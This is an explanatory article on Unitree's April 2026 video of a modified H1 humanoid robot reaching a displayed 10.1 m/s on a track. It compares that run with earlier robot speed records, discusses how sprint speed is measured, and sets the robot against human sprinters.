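# Unitree's April 2026 Humanoid Running Speed Record

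## What did Unitree's April 2026 video show?

On 11 April 2026 the Chinese company Unitree Robotics published a video of a humanoid robot sprinting on an athletics track. The robot was a modified H1, which is about as tall as an adult. In the video it runs past a speed display showing 10.1 metres per second, or about 36 kilometres per hour. Unitree rounded the speed down to 10 metres per second and announced a new world record.

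The video's caption, reproduced in NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Hits 10 Metres/Second Sprint*, begins "10 m/s!! Unitree Breaks the World Record Again" and describes the robot as having "the physique of an ordinary person" and "running at a world champion's speed." Unitree also noted that the measuring instrument may be in error. humanoid.guide's *Unitree H1 humanoid reaches 10 m/s sprint speed milestone* and Priyadarshini's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting Faster* (2026) both mention this note, but neither says how large the error might be. TechEBlog's post *Unitree H1 Humanoid Robot Sprinting Record 10m/s* treats the difference between 10 and 10.1 m/s as the margin of error, but that looks like a misreading, since the other accounts give 10.1 m/s as the reading on the device.

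Unitree is a Hangzhou company founded in 2016. CnTechPost's *Unitree robot hits 10 m/s to break world record* (2026) describes it as China's largest maker of humanoid robots, and it shipped 5,500 of them in 2025. It first became known for dog-like four-legged robots. Its first humanoid was the H1, introduced in 2023. In August 2026, four months after the video, Unitree became the first humanoid maker to list on mainland China's stock market, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported.

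### A peak, with no time for the 100 metres

The 10 metres per second is the robot's peak speed during the run. Its average speed is lower because it includes the start, when any runner is slow. Sprint races rank runners by total time, and therefore by average speed.

A top speed of 10 metres per second is easy to confuse with a 100-metre time of 10 seconds, and some of the coverage did so. Index.vn's *chinese humanoid robot runs 100 meters in 10 seconds*, which reports more than 270,000 views of the clip on X, makes this mistake in its title. To cover 100 metres in 10 seconds from a standing start, a robot must average 10 metres per second, so it has to run considerably faster than that once it is up to speed.

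Suppose a robot running 100 metres speeds up evenly over the first 30 metres to 10 metres per second, then holds that speed to the finish. It averages 5 metres per second over the first 30 metres, so they take 6 seconds, and the other 70 metres take 7. Its total time is 13 seconds, and its average speed is 7.7 metres per second. If it needs only 15 metres to reach the same top speed, its total time falls to 11.5 seconds. The same peak speed can therefore produce a wide range of race times, depending almost entirely on acceleration.

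CnTechPost and the German technology site heise online both describe the run as a 100-metre sprint test, but Unitree gave no total time for the distance, as heise online points out in *Unitree's humanoid H1 robot reaches 10.1 m/s in the 100m sprint*. With a peak speed of 10.1 metres per second, the robot would need at least 9.9 seconds to run 100 metres, even with a flying start. That is slower than the human world record of 9.58 seconds, which the Jamaican sprinter Usain Bolt set in 2009.

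### The standard H1 and the modified one

A humanoid robot moves by turning its joints. Each joint is driven by a joint motor, or actuator, which combines an electric motor with gears and sensors. The motor's strength is measured as torque, the turning force it exerts at the joint, in newton-metres. Unitree advertises the M107 motor for the standard H1. It weighs 1.9 kilograms and produces up to 360 newton-metres, which is also the company's figure for the knee. At the end of a lower leg 0.4 metres long, that torque produces a push of 900 newtons, roughly enough to hold up a 90-kilogram person.

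The table compares Unitree's specifications for the standard machine with what Unitree and the press reported about the one in the video.

| | Standard H1 | Modified H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | about 1.8 m | 1.78 to 1.8 m in press reports |
| Weight | about 47 kg | about 62 kg |
| Thigh and lower leg | 0.4 m each | 0.4 m each |
| Driven joints per leg | 5 (three hip, one knee, one ankle) | 5, according to heise online |
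| Greatest knee torque | about 360 N·m | unpublished |
| Battery | 15 Ah, 0.86 kWh | the same, according to heise online |
| Head | carries camera and laser scanner | removed |
| Hands | optional | removed |
| Top speed | 3.3 m/s | 10 m/s (display: 10.1) |

The legs are the same length in both columns, so longer legs cannot explain why the H1 ran three times as fast as before. Unitree had rated the standard model's potential speed at more than 5 metres per second, and the modified H1 doubled that.

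Unitree removed the H1's head and hands to make it faster. Surprisingly, the modified robot still weighed 15 kilograms more than the standard model, according to Hu (2026) in *China's Unitree Sets 10 m/s Humanoid Robot Record; Industry Debates Practicality*. Whatever Unitree added must therefore weigh more than 15 kilograms, about a third of the original robot's weight. Stronger joint motors are the obvious candidate. Zhou Di, an expert on the Chinese science ministry's national database, told Hu that upgraded high-torque motors had supplied the power for the run. But Unitree gave no exact specifications for the modified H1's parts, as heise online notes, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain in speed came from the motors and how much from the frame or the software.

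Reports disagree about which parts were removed from the robot. Hu says the head and hands, as does Wang (2026) in *Unitree's H1 robot runs 10 meters per second*, a China Daily report that cites the video. Another China Daily article, which survives as a repost under the title BCCCI's *Robotics success on track*, describes the robot as "stripped of its head and arms". The head-and-hands version is better supported because two separate newsrooms published it within three days of the release. Removing the hands also changed the robot less than it might seem, because the standard H1 comes without dexterous hands unless the buyer orders them.

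It is unclear whether the robot could see the track without its head. On the standard H1, the head holds the depth camera and the lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light, according to New Atlas' *Unitree H1 humanoid breaks world speed record and tackles stairs*. Yet heise online lists a depth camera and a lidar among the systems that helped the robot down the track. Both accounts could be correct if Unitree moved the sensors to the torso. Or heise online may have taken the sensors from the catalogue description of the H1, as it may have done with the battery and the number of leg joints, which match the standard model exactly. In that case, the robot may have run without seeing the track.

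The robot's height is also unclear. Unitree lists the standard H1's height as 1,520 plus 285 millimetres, without labelling the two parts. If the second number is the head and neck, which would be about the right size, then the robot on the track stood closer to 1.5 metres than to 1.8. The 1.78 metres in heise online's report is a slightly odd figure for an H1, because it is closer to the 1,788 millimetres of the H1-2, a heavier sister model with six joints in each leg and a top speed below 2 metres per second.

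The caption's phrase "physique of an ordinary person" is fair for the robot's leg length and weight, since 0.8-metre legs and a weight of 62 kilograms are common among adults, but it fits less well with a body that has no head or hands.

### What the film shows of the run

The run is short, and the robot's upper body stays nearly still as it runs. TechEBlog observes that the robot has no cables or support frame and seems to be working less hard than the person filming from the side. Notebookcheck's *It's getting close to Usain Bolt* is less favorable about the style, describing the movements as less like a top athlete's than those of the G1, a smaller Unitree humanoid that the company had shown playing basketball.

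According to heise online, the robot ran the 100 metres completely autonomously, which here means that nobody steered it. The report does not mention who gave the signal to start or how the robot stopped.

Both heise online and Notebookcheck noticed that the robot drifts off its line during the sprint. Heise online judged that this would probably have led to disqualification in an official race, where sprinters have to keep to their lanes. Notebookcheck calls the drift slight and suggests that a race-ready robot would need better sensing. That would make sense if the robot had lost its camera and lidar along with its head, but a small imbalance between the legs could push it sideways just as well, and the cause can't be determined from the video alone.

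The drift barely affects the speed. A standard lane is 1.22 metres wide, and a runner who drifts across one whole lane over 100 metres covers less than a centimetre of extra ground. But if another robot or a person were in the next lane, the drift would cause a collision with a 62-kilogram robot moving at 10 metres per second.

### Where and when the run took place

Accounts of where the run took place contradict each other. Hu writes that the modified H1 set the record in Beijing on 11 April, during a test event for the humanoid robot half-marathon scheduled for 19 April. Priyadarshini, humanoid.guide and heise online say the run took place on an athletics track.

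The Beijing Municipal Government's description of the test event makes Hu's version hard to accept. *Race to Start This Weekend! Robot Runners Gear up with Night Training* (2026) dates the event from the evening of 11 April to the early hours of 12 April. More than 70 teams ran the full 21.0975 kilometres on main roads and through parks, including an H1 in a black "battle suit" that briefly outpaced its electric support vehicle on some stretches. The article separately mentions that the H1 had already reached 10 metres per second "in testing". Index.vn also treats the sprint and the night trials as separate.

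The timing also makes it unlikely that Unitree filmed the run at the test event. Hu dates the video's release to the day of the event, which only began that evening, so Unitree would have had to film, edit and publish the run before midnight. It is much more likely that one report combined two pieces of news about the same robot from the same weekend. The sprint in the video took place on an athletics track at an earlier session.

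CnTechPost dates the announcement to Saturday 11 April, as do Wang and Hu, but Heise online says Sunday. Germany is six hours behind China in April, so a Saturday release in China could not have fallen on Sunday in Germany. Heise online embeds the YouTube copy, however, and Unitree may have uploaded the video there a day after releasing it in China. Saturday 11 April is the safer date for the first release.

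The date of the run is unclear. CnTechPost calls the test "recent", Wang writes that the robot reached the speed "recently", and Zhou, in *Unitree H1 sets 10ms global speed record*, mentions only a test video. In March, Unitree's founder told a business forum that humanoid robots would outrun Usain Bolt by the middle of the year, but no report states whether the modified H1 had already made its run by the time of the forum.

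## How was the speed measured, and was it a world record?

The figure of 10.1 metres per second comes from one display beside the track. humanoid.guide calls the instrument a "timing device", and no coverage describes it more specifically. The choice of instrument matters because another Chinese humanoid, MirrorMe's Bolt, had reached 10 metres per second two months earlier. The modified H1's reported speed was only 0.1 metres per second, or 1 per cent, higher, so a small measurement error could account for the difference.

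### Radar, light gates and video

A radar gun bounces radio waves off a runner and measures the change in their frequency, which grows with the runner's speed. The gun measures many times a second, so its readings approximate the speed at each moment, and the highest reading is the peak speed. *Gradual vs. Maximal Acceleration*, a study of sprinting in team sports, used a gun that took 31.25 readings a second and was accurate to 0.1 km/h, or about 0.03 m/s. At 10 m/s, a runner covers 32 centimetres between readings.

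A radar gun measures only the part of the runner's motion that points along its beam. If the beam is 10 degrees off the runner's line, a true speed of 10 m/s reads as 9.85 m/s. This error always lowers the reading. An echo from a foot swinging forward raises it, because the foot moves much faster than the body. Software smooths out these high readings, and the amount of smoothing affects the peak speed that remains.

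A laser gun measures distance by timing how long its light takes to return, and calculates speed from the change in distance. If it takes 100 readings a second, a runner at 10 m/s moves 10 centimetres between readings. An error of one centimetre in one distance, as when the beam slips from the runner's back to an elbow, then makes the calculated speed wrong by 10 per cent, so these raw data need smoothing too. In *A Comparison of Sprint Mechanical Parameters* (van den Tillaar, Haugen and Falch, 2022), 34 handball players sprinted 30 metres. The peak speed taken directly from the laser was significantly higher than the maximum calculated with a standard spreadsheet model of the sprint. A likely reason is that a runner slows slightly at each landing and speeds up at each push-off, and the model smooths out these changes.

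With careful use, radar and laser guns are both accurate enough to distinguish 10.0 from 10.1 m/s. *Assessing anaerobic speed reserve*, a systematic review of ways to measure top running speed, includes one study that checked radar and laser against a linear encoder, which records movement directly. The results differed by about 0.1 km/h, or roughly 0.03 m/s.

Light gates work differently. Each gate is a beam of infrared or laser light across the track, and a clock records when the runner interrupts it. Two gates a known distance apart give the average speed between them:

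speed = distance between the gates ÷ time between the two signals

If the gates stand 1 metre apart, a robot running at 10 m/s takes 0.100 seconds to run between them. A timing error of 1 millisecond would change the measured speed by about 1 per cent, to 9.9 or 10.1 m/s. Placing one gate a centimetre out of position has the same effect. With the gates 10 metres apart, the effect of either error is a tenth as large, but the result is an average over 10 metres and may miss a short peak.

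According to *A Novel Inexpensive Camera-Based Photoelectric Barrier System*, the sensors react within about a millisecond, but a comparison with three-dimensional motion capture found photocells accurate to about 30 milliseconds. Most of the difference probably comes from the runner's shape rather than the electronics. If a runner passes gates 1 metre apart at 10 m/s, and breaks the first beam with an arm and the second with the chest 10 centimetres behind it, the measured time is 0.11 seconds instead of 0.10 and the measured speed drops to 9.1 m/s. If the chest breaks the first beam and the arm the second, the measured speed rises to 11.1 m/s. Better systems use two beams side by side at each gate and count a crossing only when the runner blocks both.

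*Concurrent-Validity and Reliability of Photocells in Sport*, another systematic review, found single-beam gates poor over the first 10 metres from a standing start but excellent when the runner is already at speed, as the modified H1 was when it passed its display. But the two studies in *Assessing anaerobic speed reserve* that compared gates with radar found differences of 0.13 to 0.76 km/h in top speed. The larger difference is about 0.2 m/s, twice the difference between 10.0 and 10.1 m/s.

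The third method needs only a camera. An observer counts the video frames a runner takes to pass between two markings, converts the count to a time, and divides the distance by that time. Phone cameras commonly record 60 frames a second, so a runner moving at 10 m/s takes 60 frames to cover 10 metres. Miscounting by one frame changes the result by about 0.17 m/s.

Perspective can cause a larger error. *Validity of a Smartphone-Based Application for Determining Sprinting Performance* used a phone on a tripod 10.5 metres from the running line, opposite the middle of a 10-metre stretch. In that setup, a runner who strays 1 metre towards the camera crosses the view in only 9.05 metres. An observer who still counts 10 metres gets a speed 10 per cent too high. Frame counting also depends on the film playing at its true speed. It can therefore expose a gross exaggeration in a published video, but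 it can't settle a difference of 0.1 m/s.

If Unitree's "timing device" was a pair of light gates 1 metre apart, with a clock that counts whole milliseconds, it could have shown 10.0 or 10.1 m/s but nothing in between. The company's note about a possible error would then make sense. An error of 1 or 2 per cent in either direction would put the robot's speed between 9.9 and 10.3 m/s. That hardly changes the comparison with earlier H1s, but it leaves unclear whether the robot was faster than MirrorMe's Bolt.

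### From 2.5 to 4.8 metres per second

The speeds that people quote as robot running records are a mixture of peaks and averages, and some come from the makers' own videos.

| Date | Robot | Speed | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | ASIMO (Honda) | 2.5 m/s | running speed listed by Guinness |
| May 2022 | Cassie (Oregon State University), legs only | 4.0 m/s | average over 100 m |
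| March 2024 | H1 (Unitree) | 3.3 m/s | top speed in a company video |
| August 2025 | H1 (Unitree) | 4.78 m/s | top speed at the 2025 Games |
| August 2025 | Tiangong Ultra (X-Humanoid) | 3.7 m/s | average over 100 m |
| February 2026 | MirrorMe's Bolt | 10 m/s | peak on a treadmill |
| April 2026 | modified H1 (Unitree) | 10.1 m/s | peak on a track |

Unitree first claimed the record in 2024. The text accompanying its video, reproduced in Wevolver's *Unitree H1 Breaking humanoid robot speed world record* (2024), gave the previous best as "about 2.5m/s" without naming a robot. Popular Science's *Oh good, the humanoid robots are running even faster now* attributed that speed to Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas and called it a Guinness World Record of 5.59 miles per hour.

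That is probably a mix-up. The Guinness World Records entry *Fastest-running humanoid robot* lists Honda's 48-kilogram ASIMO at 9 kilometres per hour (5.59 miles per hour, or 2.5 metres per second). Atlas may have been about as fast, but Guinness credited the speed to ASIMO. ASIMO was only about 1.3 metres tall, so the "full-size" category in which Unitree claimed its record may not have had an official holder.

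The H1 reached 3.3 m/s in a video that Unitree released on 1 March 2024. New Atlas described the robot as speed-walking that same day, and Popular Science also described it as walking. Science Times (2024) reported on 18 March that the H1 had broken a Guinness record. Guinness's humanoid page still named ASIMO in January 2026, so the 3.3 m/s was a record only by Unitree's own account.

Several reports from April 2026 give the wrong date for the H1's speed of 3.3 m/s. Hu and CnTechPost both place it in August 2025, perhaps because the H1 won several races in Beijing that month. Their dating makes progress look faster than it was, because it implies that the H1 tripled its speed in eight months. The increase from 3.3 m/s to 10 m/s took about 25 months. By August 2025 the H1 was already running at 4.78 m/s, and its speed more than doubled over the next eight months.

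Cassie, a bipedal (two-legged) robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, had already run faster than the 2024 H1. On 11 May 2022, a team from Oregon State University had it run 100 metres in 24.73 seconds, an average of 4.04 m/s. Its top speed was slightly higher, according to The Robot Report, because it had to start and finish the run standing still. Cassie is not a humanoid, since it is a pair of legs with a small body on top and has no torso or arms.

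### The 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games

The first large set of timed races for humanoids took place in Beijing in August 2025, at the World Humanoid Robot Games. About 280 teams from 16 countries competed in athletics and other events, including football, kickboxing and hotel cleaning. The races were indoors, in the speed-skating hall built for the 2022 Winter Olympics. According to Gizmodo's *The Biggest Winners of China’s World Humanoid Robot Games* (2025), some robots froze at the start or failed to finish, and one lost an arm mid-race.

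Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing robotics centre X-Humanoid, won the 100 metres with an official time of 21.50 seconds (Euronews, *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing*, 2025). Its actual time was 26.87 seconds. According to heise online, the organisers gave it a time credit because it ran autonomously, unlike the other robots in the race.

Tiangong Ultra's official time of 21.50 seconds is its actual time of 26.87 seconds multiplied by 0.8, so the organisers seem to have taken off a fifth as a credit for autonomy. This is a reasonable way to encourage autonomy, since a robot that has to keep its own course is doing more than one steered by a person, but it makes the official time useless as a measure of speed. A remotely steered rival that finished in 25 seconds would have lost despite crossing the line first. The official time also beats Cassie's 24.73 seconds,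 although Tiangong Ultra actually ran more than two seconds slower than Cassie, at an average of 3.72 m/s.

Unitree won four gold medals in running events, which Gizmodo lists as the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres, the 100-metre hurdles and the 4×100-metre relay. The H1 won the 1,500 metres in 6 minutes 34 seconds, an average of 3.81 m/s, which is slightly faster than Tiangong Ultra's average over 100 metres.

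Tech Edition's *China hosts the first world humanoid robot games with record-breaking performances* lists the 100-metre sprint, rather than the hurdles, as Unitree's fourth gold, with a time of 33.71 seconds. This conflicts with Tiangong Ultra's victory in the sprint. The time most likely belongs to the 100-metre hurdles, because it corresponds to 2.97 m/s, well below the H1's pace over 1,500 metres. That would be odd on a flat track but plausible over hurdles.

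Tech Edition also gives Unitree's figure for the H1's top speed at the Games, 4.78 m/s. That was close to Unitree's advertised potential speed of more than 5 m/s for the standard robot. Six months after the Games, another company showed a humanoid running twice as fast.

### MirrorMe's Bolt

On 2 February 2026, the Chinese robotics company MirrorMe released a film of a full-size humanoid named after Usain Bolt. MirrorMe developed the robot with Kaierda and a humanoid robotics institute at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. It is 175 centimetres tall and weighs 75 kilograms. China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026) gives the same measurements and attributes the record claim to the developers.

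The film shows the robot racing Wang Hongtao, MirrorMe's founder, on treadmills. Gong (2026) reports in *Chinese humanoid robot shatters world speed record with 10 m/s sprint* that Wang eventually could not keep up, while the robot kept a steady stride until the speedometer topped out at 10 m/s. If that was also the treadmill's limit, the robot may have been capable of running faster. Gong adds that it could in theory run 100 metres in exactly 10 seconds, but this again ignores the time needed to accelerate from the start.

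The Zhejiang University centre that houses the institute calls the robot the first full-size humanoid to reach a peak running speed of 10 m/s and states that the footage plays in real time (HIC-ZJU, 2026). In its own post, quoted by the South African technology site Stuff, MirrorMe also says that the film contains no computer-generated images.

Reports disagree about whether the run took place outdoors. Mugglehead's *Humanoid robot Bolt hits 10 metres per second in real-world test* mentions "outdoor testing", but CyberGuy's *World’s fastest humanoid robot runs 22 MPH* describes a controlled testing facility and a split-screen treadmill test, and Stuff writes that the robot had not yet left the lab. SVC Online's *Bolt is the world’s fastest humanoid robot* may show how the confusion arose. It reports MirrorMe's claim that this was the first such speed "outside of lab testing", which a writer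 could easily misread as "outdoors". Accounts of the film describe only the treadmill setting in any detail, so it is the safer basis for comparison.

### Is a treadmill run the same as a track run?

If a treadmill belt moves backwards at a perfectly steady 10 m/s, a runner staying in place on it has to make the same movements, with the same forces, as a runner crossing solid ground at 10 m/s, because the laws of motion are the same in both cases. In practice, treadmill and ground running differ in air resistance, the behaviour of real belts and how the runner gets up to speed.

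Runners on a track face air resistance that runners on a treadmill do not. *Mechanical Properties of Treadmill Surfaces Compared to Other Overground Sport Surfaces* cites evidence that this difference begins to matter above about 16 km/h. The modified H1 ran at 36 km/h (10 m/s), and because air resistance grows with the square of speed, it faced about five times the resistance it would have met at 16 km/h. For a body of roughly human size, the force at that speed is roughly 25 to 30 newtons, or 4 to 5 per cent of the weight of a 62-kilogram robot. Overcoming it takes 250 to 300 watts, which MirrorMe's Bolt did not have to supply because it ran on a treadmill.

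*Non-ideal behavior of a treadmill depends on gait phase, speed, and weight* points out that most treadmill research assumes a steady belt speed, although real belts speed up and slow down as feet land and push off. A heavy robot landing hard would probably slow the belt briefly before the motor brought it back up to speed. The speedometer also shows the belt's speed, not the runner's. If the robot drifts back 1 metre over five seconds while the display reads 10 m/s, it is running at an average of 9.8 m/s. However, a treadmill has no timing beams for a stray arm to break, and its reading can be checked throughout the run.

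Acceleration makes a larger difference. To reach 10 m/s on a track, a 62-kilogram robot has to give itself about 3,100 joules of kinetic energy before the straight ends. On a treadmill, the motor can bring the belt up to speed as gradually as the operator likes. The robot still has to move its legs fast enough, but without the extra forward push of a sprint start.

A treadmill is harder than a track in one respect, because the robot has to hold its position closely or fall off the short, narrow belt. The modified H1 drifted off its line on the track with no consequence, but the same drift might have ended a treadmill run.

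Research on people gives some support for treating treadmill and overground running as equivalent. *Is Motorized Treadmill Running Biomechanically Comparable to Overground Running?*, a meta-analysis of studies in which the same people ran both ways, found the main measures largely comparable, with differences in foot angle at landing, knee bend and vertical pelvis movement. But most treadmill studies use speeds below 16 km/h (about 4.4 m/s), and human runners adjust to a new surface without being told to, which a robot's control program may not do. A 10 m/s treadmill run is therefore good evidence that the robot's legs can move fast enough, but weaker evidence that it could run that fast on a track.

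### What "again" can mean

Unitree's caption opens with "Breaks the World Record Again". The simplest explanation for "again" is that Unitree had also claimed the record in 2024, with 3.3 m/s. That doesn't settle whether the April 2026 run broke a record, because MirrorMe's Bolt had already reached 10 m/s.

Unitree could defend its record claim by citing the display, which showed its modified H1 reaching 10.1 m/s, compared with 10.0 m/s for MirrorMe's robot. This is the weakest defence, because a timing error of one millisecond over a 1-metre gap would change the result by about as much as the difference between the two robots, and Unitree itself warned of an error. Unitree's own caption gives the speed as 10 m/s, and a photo caption in Gong's report says MirrorMe's robot ran at "over 10 m/s".

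Nobody has established weight classes for running robots, but the record claim may also rest on body weight. The caption stresses the robot's ordinary physique, and the modified H1 was 13 kilograms lighter than its rival. However, the rival also has an ordinary human build, at 75 kilograms and 175 centimetres.

The track is a much better argument. The modified H1 accelerated under its own power, ran against air resistance and reached 10 m/s over solid ground, and the film of MirrorMe's Bolt shows none of these things. This argument fails too if Mugglehead's report of outdoor tests is correct, but the other accounts make that report unlikely. MirrorMe's Bolt was therefore the first full-size humanoid to show a running speed of 10 m/s, and the modified H1 was most likely the first to do it on a track. Unitree's caption is broader, mentioning neither the track nor the earlier robot.

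### Who keeps the records?

Unitree's claim did not go through a record-keeping body. Guinness World Records, the best-known one, has no entry that fits the April run well.

The Guinness World Records sprint category for two-legged robots is *Fastest 100 m by a bipedal robot*. Cassie holds the record with a time of 24.73 seconds, set in 2022. The rules require the robot to start from a standing pose and return to one after the finish. Guinness says the record is "not just a measure of momentary top-speed" and that a robot cannot simply run the distance and crash. Cassie's Oregon State team found stopping especially hard. If Unitree's modified H1 ran the full 100 metres, it almost certainly took far less than 24.73 seconds, but Unitree published neither a time nor evidence of a controlled stop.

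The humanoid category suits a peak speed better, but its entry is out of date. ASIMO's 2.5 m/s was still on Guinness's page in January 2026, almost two years after the H1 had passed it. Guinness relies largely on applications, so a robot can be the fastest in the world for years without appearing on the list if its maker never applies.

Guinness has continued to update other robot records. In 2025 it recognised White Rhino, a four-legged robot from Zhejiang University, for running 100 metres in 16.33 seconds, according to Ngo's *China's robot dog sets Guinness world record for 100m sprint* (2025). The previous best for a four-legged robot was 19.87 seconds, by South Korea's Hound. In November 2025 Guinness recognised the humanoid AgiBot A2 for walking about 100 kilometres from Suzhou to Shanghai, according to PhilSTAR L!fe's *Chinese humanoid robot's three-day walk sets world record* (2025).

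Neither Guinness running entry for two-legged robots appears to have changed since. heise online found that Cassie was still the holder in April 2026, and there is no sign of a new one after that, even though OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in August. A more recent application could still be under review.

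The other body is the World Humanoid Robot Sports Federation, which sanctions the Beijing Games. The Games' organisers launched it at the closing ceremony in August 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* uses the term "competition records" for results there, so they cover performances at the event, not runs a company films on its own track.

Marathon Handbook's *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19* notes that, unlike in human athletics, nobody outside the robot industry ratifies these results. In February 2025 the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo finished a half-marathon in Barcelona in 56 minutes 42 seconds, faster than anyone before him. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, refused to recognise the record because the pace vehicle had sheltered him from the wind. Even World Athletics would have had no category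 for Unitree's figure, because it keeps no world record for peak speed.

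## Could the robot outrun most people?

The modified H1 could outrun almost anyone who is not a trained sprinter over a long enough straight. Its peak speed of 10.1 metres per second is about one and a half times that of an untrained young adult. The result over the first 20 or 30 metres is much less certain because it depends on the robot's acceleration, which Unitree has not published.

### How fast people run

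Most studies of sprinting test athletes, so ordinary people's top speeds are hard to estimate. An exception is *Spatiotemporal inflection points in human running* (Goto, Ogawa and colleagues, 2021), which included a group with no history of regular sport. The volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, each ran past a camera 30 times, at speeds from very slow to as fast as they could. They had a run-up, so the start did not affect the result. Top speeds in the sedentary group were mostly below 8 m/s.

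Goto and colleagues measured the speed at which runners stop lengthening their steps and start quickening them instead, and reported it both in metres per second and as a percentage of top speed. For the sedentary group it was 4.50 m/s, or 68.6 per cent of top speed, which implies an average top speed of about 6.6 m/s. The same calculation gives 7.5 m/s for people who played other sports, 8.0 m/s for distance runners and 9.1 m/s for sprinters, although the study's text gives a figure nearer 10 m/s for the sprinters. Nobody wore spiked shoes, which may have slowed the sprinters.

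National-team athletes are faster than most people, but most are much slower than the robot. *Sprint mechanical variables in elite athletes* (Haugen, Breitschädel and Seiler, 2019) covers 40-metre sprints by 666 Norwegian internationals from 23 sports. Over the last 10 metres, male footballers averaged 8.9 m/s and female footballers 7.8 m/s. Male sprinters averaged 9.6 m/s and were probably still accelerating at the finish. No group in any sport averaged the robot's 10.1 m/s over that stretch.

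The robot's closest human match is a group of 79 male sprinters, mostly of student age, whom Miyashiro, Nagahara and colleagues (2019) filmed for *Kinematics of Maximal Speed Sprinting*. The sprinters averaged 9.90 m/s between the 40- and 50-metre marks, and the fastest reached 10.97 m/s. If their speeds were normally distributed, about a third of them were faster than the modified H1. In other tests of trained sprinters, average speeds ranged from 9.33 to 10.84 m/s for men and from 8.88 to 9.73 m/s for women, according to *Relationship between anthropometric and kinematic measures to practice velocity*.

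In its caption, Unitree promised "a world champion's speed", which is an overstatement. *The Training and Development of Elite Sprint Performance* (Haugen, Seiler and colleagues, 2019) lists split times from international championships. Women who finish the 100 metres in 11.11 to 11.20 seconds take 1.98 seconds to run from 60 to 80 metres, an average of 10.1 m/s. That is a very good sprinter's speed, but according to *On the Existence of Step-To-Step Breakpoint Transitions in Accelerated Sprinting*, the fastest women exceed 11 m/s and the fastest men exceed 12 m/s.

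The table also includes two groups of athletic but non-elite runners. *Gradual vs. Maximal Acceleration* used radar to measure the speed of field-sport athletes after a gradual build-up. *Biarticular gastrocnemii muscles increase their joint energy transfer potential* used a treadmill to test young men with several years of sprint-related training.

| Runners | Top speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sedentary young adults | 6.6 m/s | calculated from Goto and colleagues |
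| Female national-team footballers | 7.8 m/s | average from 30 to 40 m |
| Field-sport athletes | 8.3 m/s | radar |
| Young men with sprint-related training | 8.5 m/s | treadmill |
| Male national-team footballers | 8.9 m/s | average from 30 to 40 m |
| Male sprinters, 100 m in about 11.1 s | 9.9 m/s | film, 40 to 50 m |
| **Modified H1** | **10.1 m/s** | **trackside display** |
| Women, 100 m in 11.11 to 11.20 s | 10.1 m/s | average from 60 to 80 m |
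| Men, 100 m in 10.01 to 10.10 s | 11.5 m/s | average from 60 to 80 m |

Nearly all these people were young. Adults overall are older and slower, so the robot's lead over a typical adult is larger than the first row suggests.

### Usain Bolt's average and his peak

Some press coverage made the robot's speed look much closer to Usain Bolt's than it was. Both heise online and Notebookcheck compared its 10.1 m/s with his 10.44 m/s, a gap of only 3 per cent. But 10.44 m/s is his average over his entire 9.58-second world record race. Both reports identify it as an average, yet a reader who sees the two numbers side by side will easily conclude that the robot was almost as fast as Bolt.

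His peak speed was about 2 m/s higher. During the race in Berlin, a laser behind the start line measured the distance to his lower back 100 times a second. *Multicomponent Velocity Measurement for Linear Sprinting* (Štuhec, Planjšek and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and found a maximum of 12.32 m/s, a little over 52 metres into the race.

That figure is probably slightly too low. The German Athletics Federation's *Biomechanical analyses of selected events at the 12th IAAF World Championships* gives his time from 60 to 80 metres as 1.61 seconds, an average of about 12.4 m/s, and his peak speed can't have been lower than that average. The reanalysis may have smoothed the speed data enough to lower the peak.

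The modified H1's peak speed was about 18 per cent below Usain Bolt's. With both at top speed, he would have pulled away by more than 2 metres every second. He also reached the robot's peak speed early in his race, and was already running at 11.1 m/s after about 24 metres, according to Štuhec and colleagues. In February, Stuff made the fairer comparison between the 10 m/s of MirrorMe's Bolt robot and the sprinter's top speed of about 44 km/h (12.2 m/s). According to TechSpot's *Unitree shows off its new Superman robot* (2026), a newer Unitree prototype had reached 12.66 m/s by August, which exceeds the sprinter's peak.

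### What the start costs

A simple equation describes how a sprinter gathers speed. It goes back to work by Furusawa, Hill and Parkinson in 1927, as *Radar Sensor Data Fitting for Accurate Linear Sprint Modelling* recounts:

v(t) = vmax(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here v(t) is the speed t seconds after the first movement, and vmax is the top speed. The constant τ (the Greek letter tau) is the time in seconds the runner takes to reach 63.2 per cent of top speed, as *Effects of the Flying Start on Estimated Short Sprint Profiles* explains. The acceleration at the start is vmax/τ.

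Adding up the speed over time gives the distance, in the form that *Assessing Sprint Mechanical Outputs Derived from LPS, Radar and Laser Technologies* uses for basketball players (leaving out its correction for a moving start):

x(t) = vmax[t − τ(1 − e^(−t/τ))]

By the end of a 100-metre race, t is usually several times larger than τ, and the exponential term has shrunk almost to nothing. The distance is then close to vmax(t − τ), which rearranges to

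time for 100 m ≈ 100/vmax + τ

So the start costs a runner about τ seconds compared with someone who crosses the start line already at full speed.

τ varies little among people. Clark and Ryan (2022), in *Hip Torque Is a Mechanistic Link Between Sprint Acceleration and Maximum Velocity*, calculate values between 1.15 and 1.25 seconds for four representative athletes with top speeds from 7.0 to 11.9 m/s. They attribute this to hip torque, which drives the body forward in the first steps and swings the legs back and forth at top speed. A runner with stronger hips therefore has both faster acceleration and a higher top speed, and the ratio between them hardly changes. Usain Bolt roughly fits this pattern, with a τ of 1.3 to 1.4 seconds based on his running time of 9.43 seconds, which excludes his reaction time of 0.146 seconds. Part of that τ comes from slowing down near the finish.

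A robot might not fit this model at all. Its engineers could limit its acceleration in software to keep it from falling, without lowering its top speed. The modified H1's τ in April is unknown, so the table shows three possible values, all with a top speed of 10.1 m/s.

| τ | Acceleration at the start | 40 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (instant start) | unlimited | 4.0 s | 9.90 s |
| 1.2 s (like a person) | 8.4 m/s² | 5.1 s | 11.1 s |
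| 3 s | 3.4 m/s² | 6.6 s | 12.9 s |

Even with the instant start in the first row, which is physically impossible, the robot would have finished fourth in the 2009 final, behind Usain Bolt, Tyson Gay and Asafa Powell.

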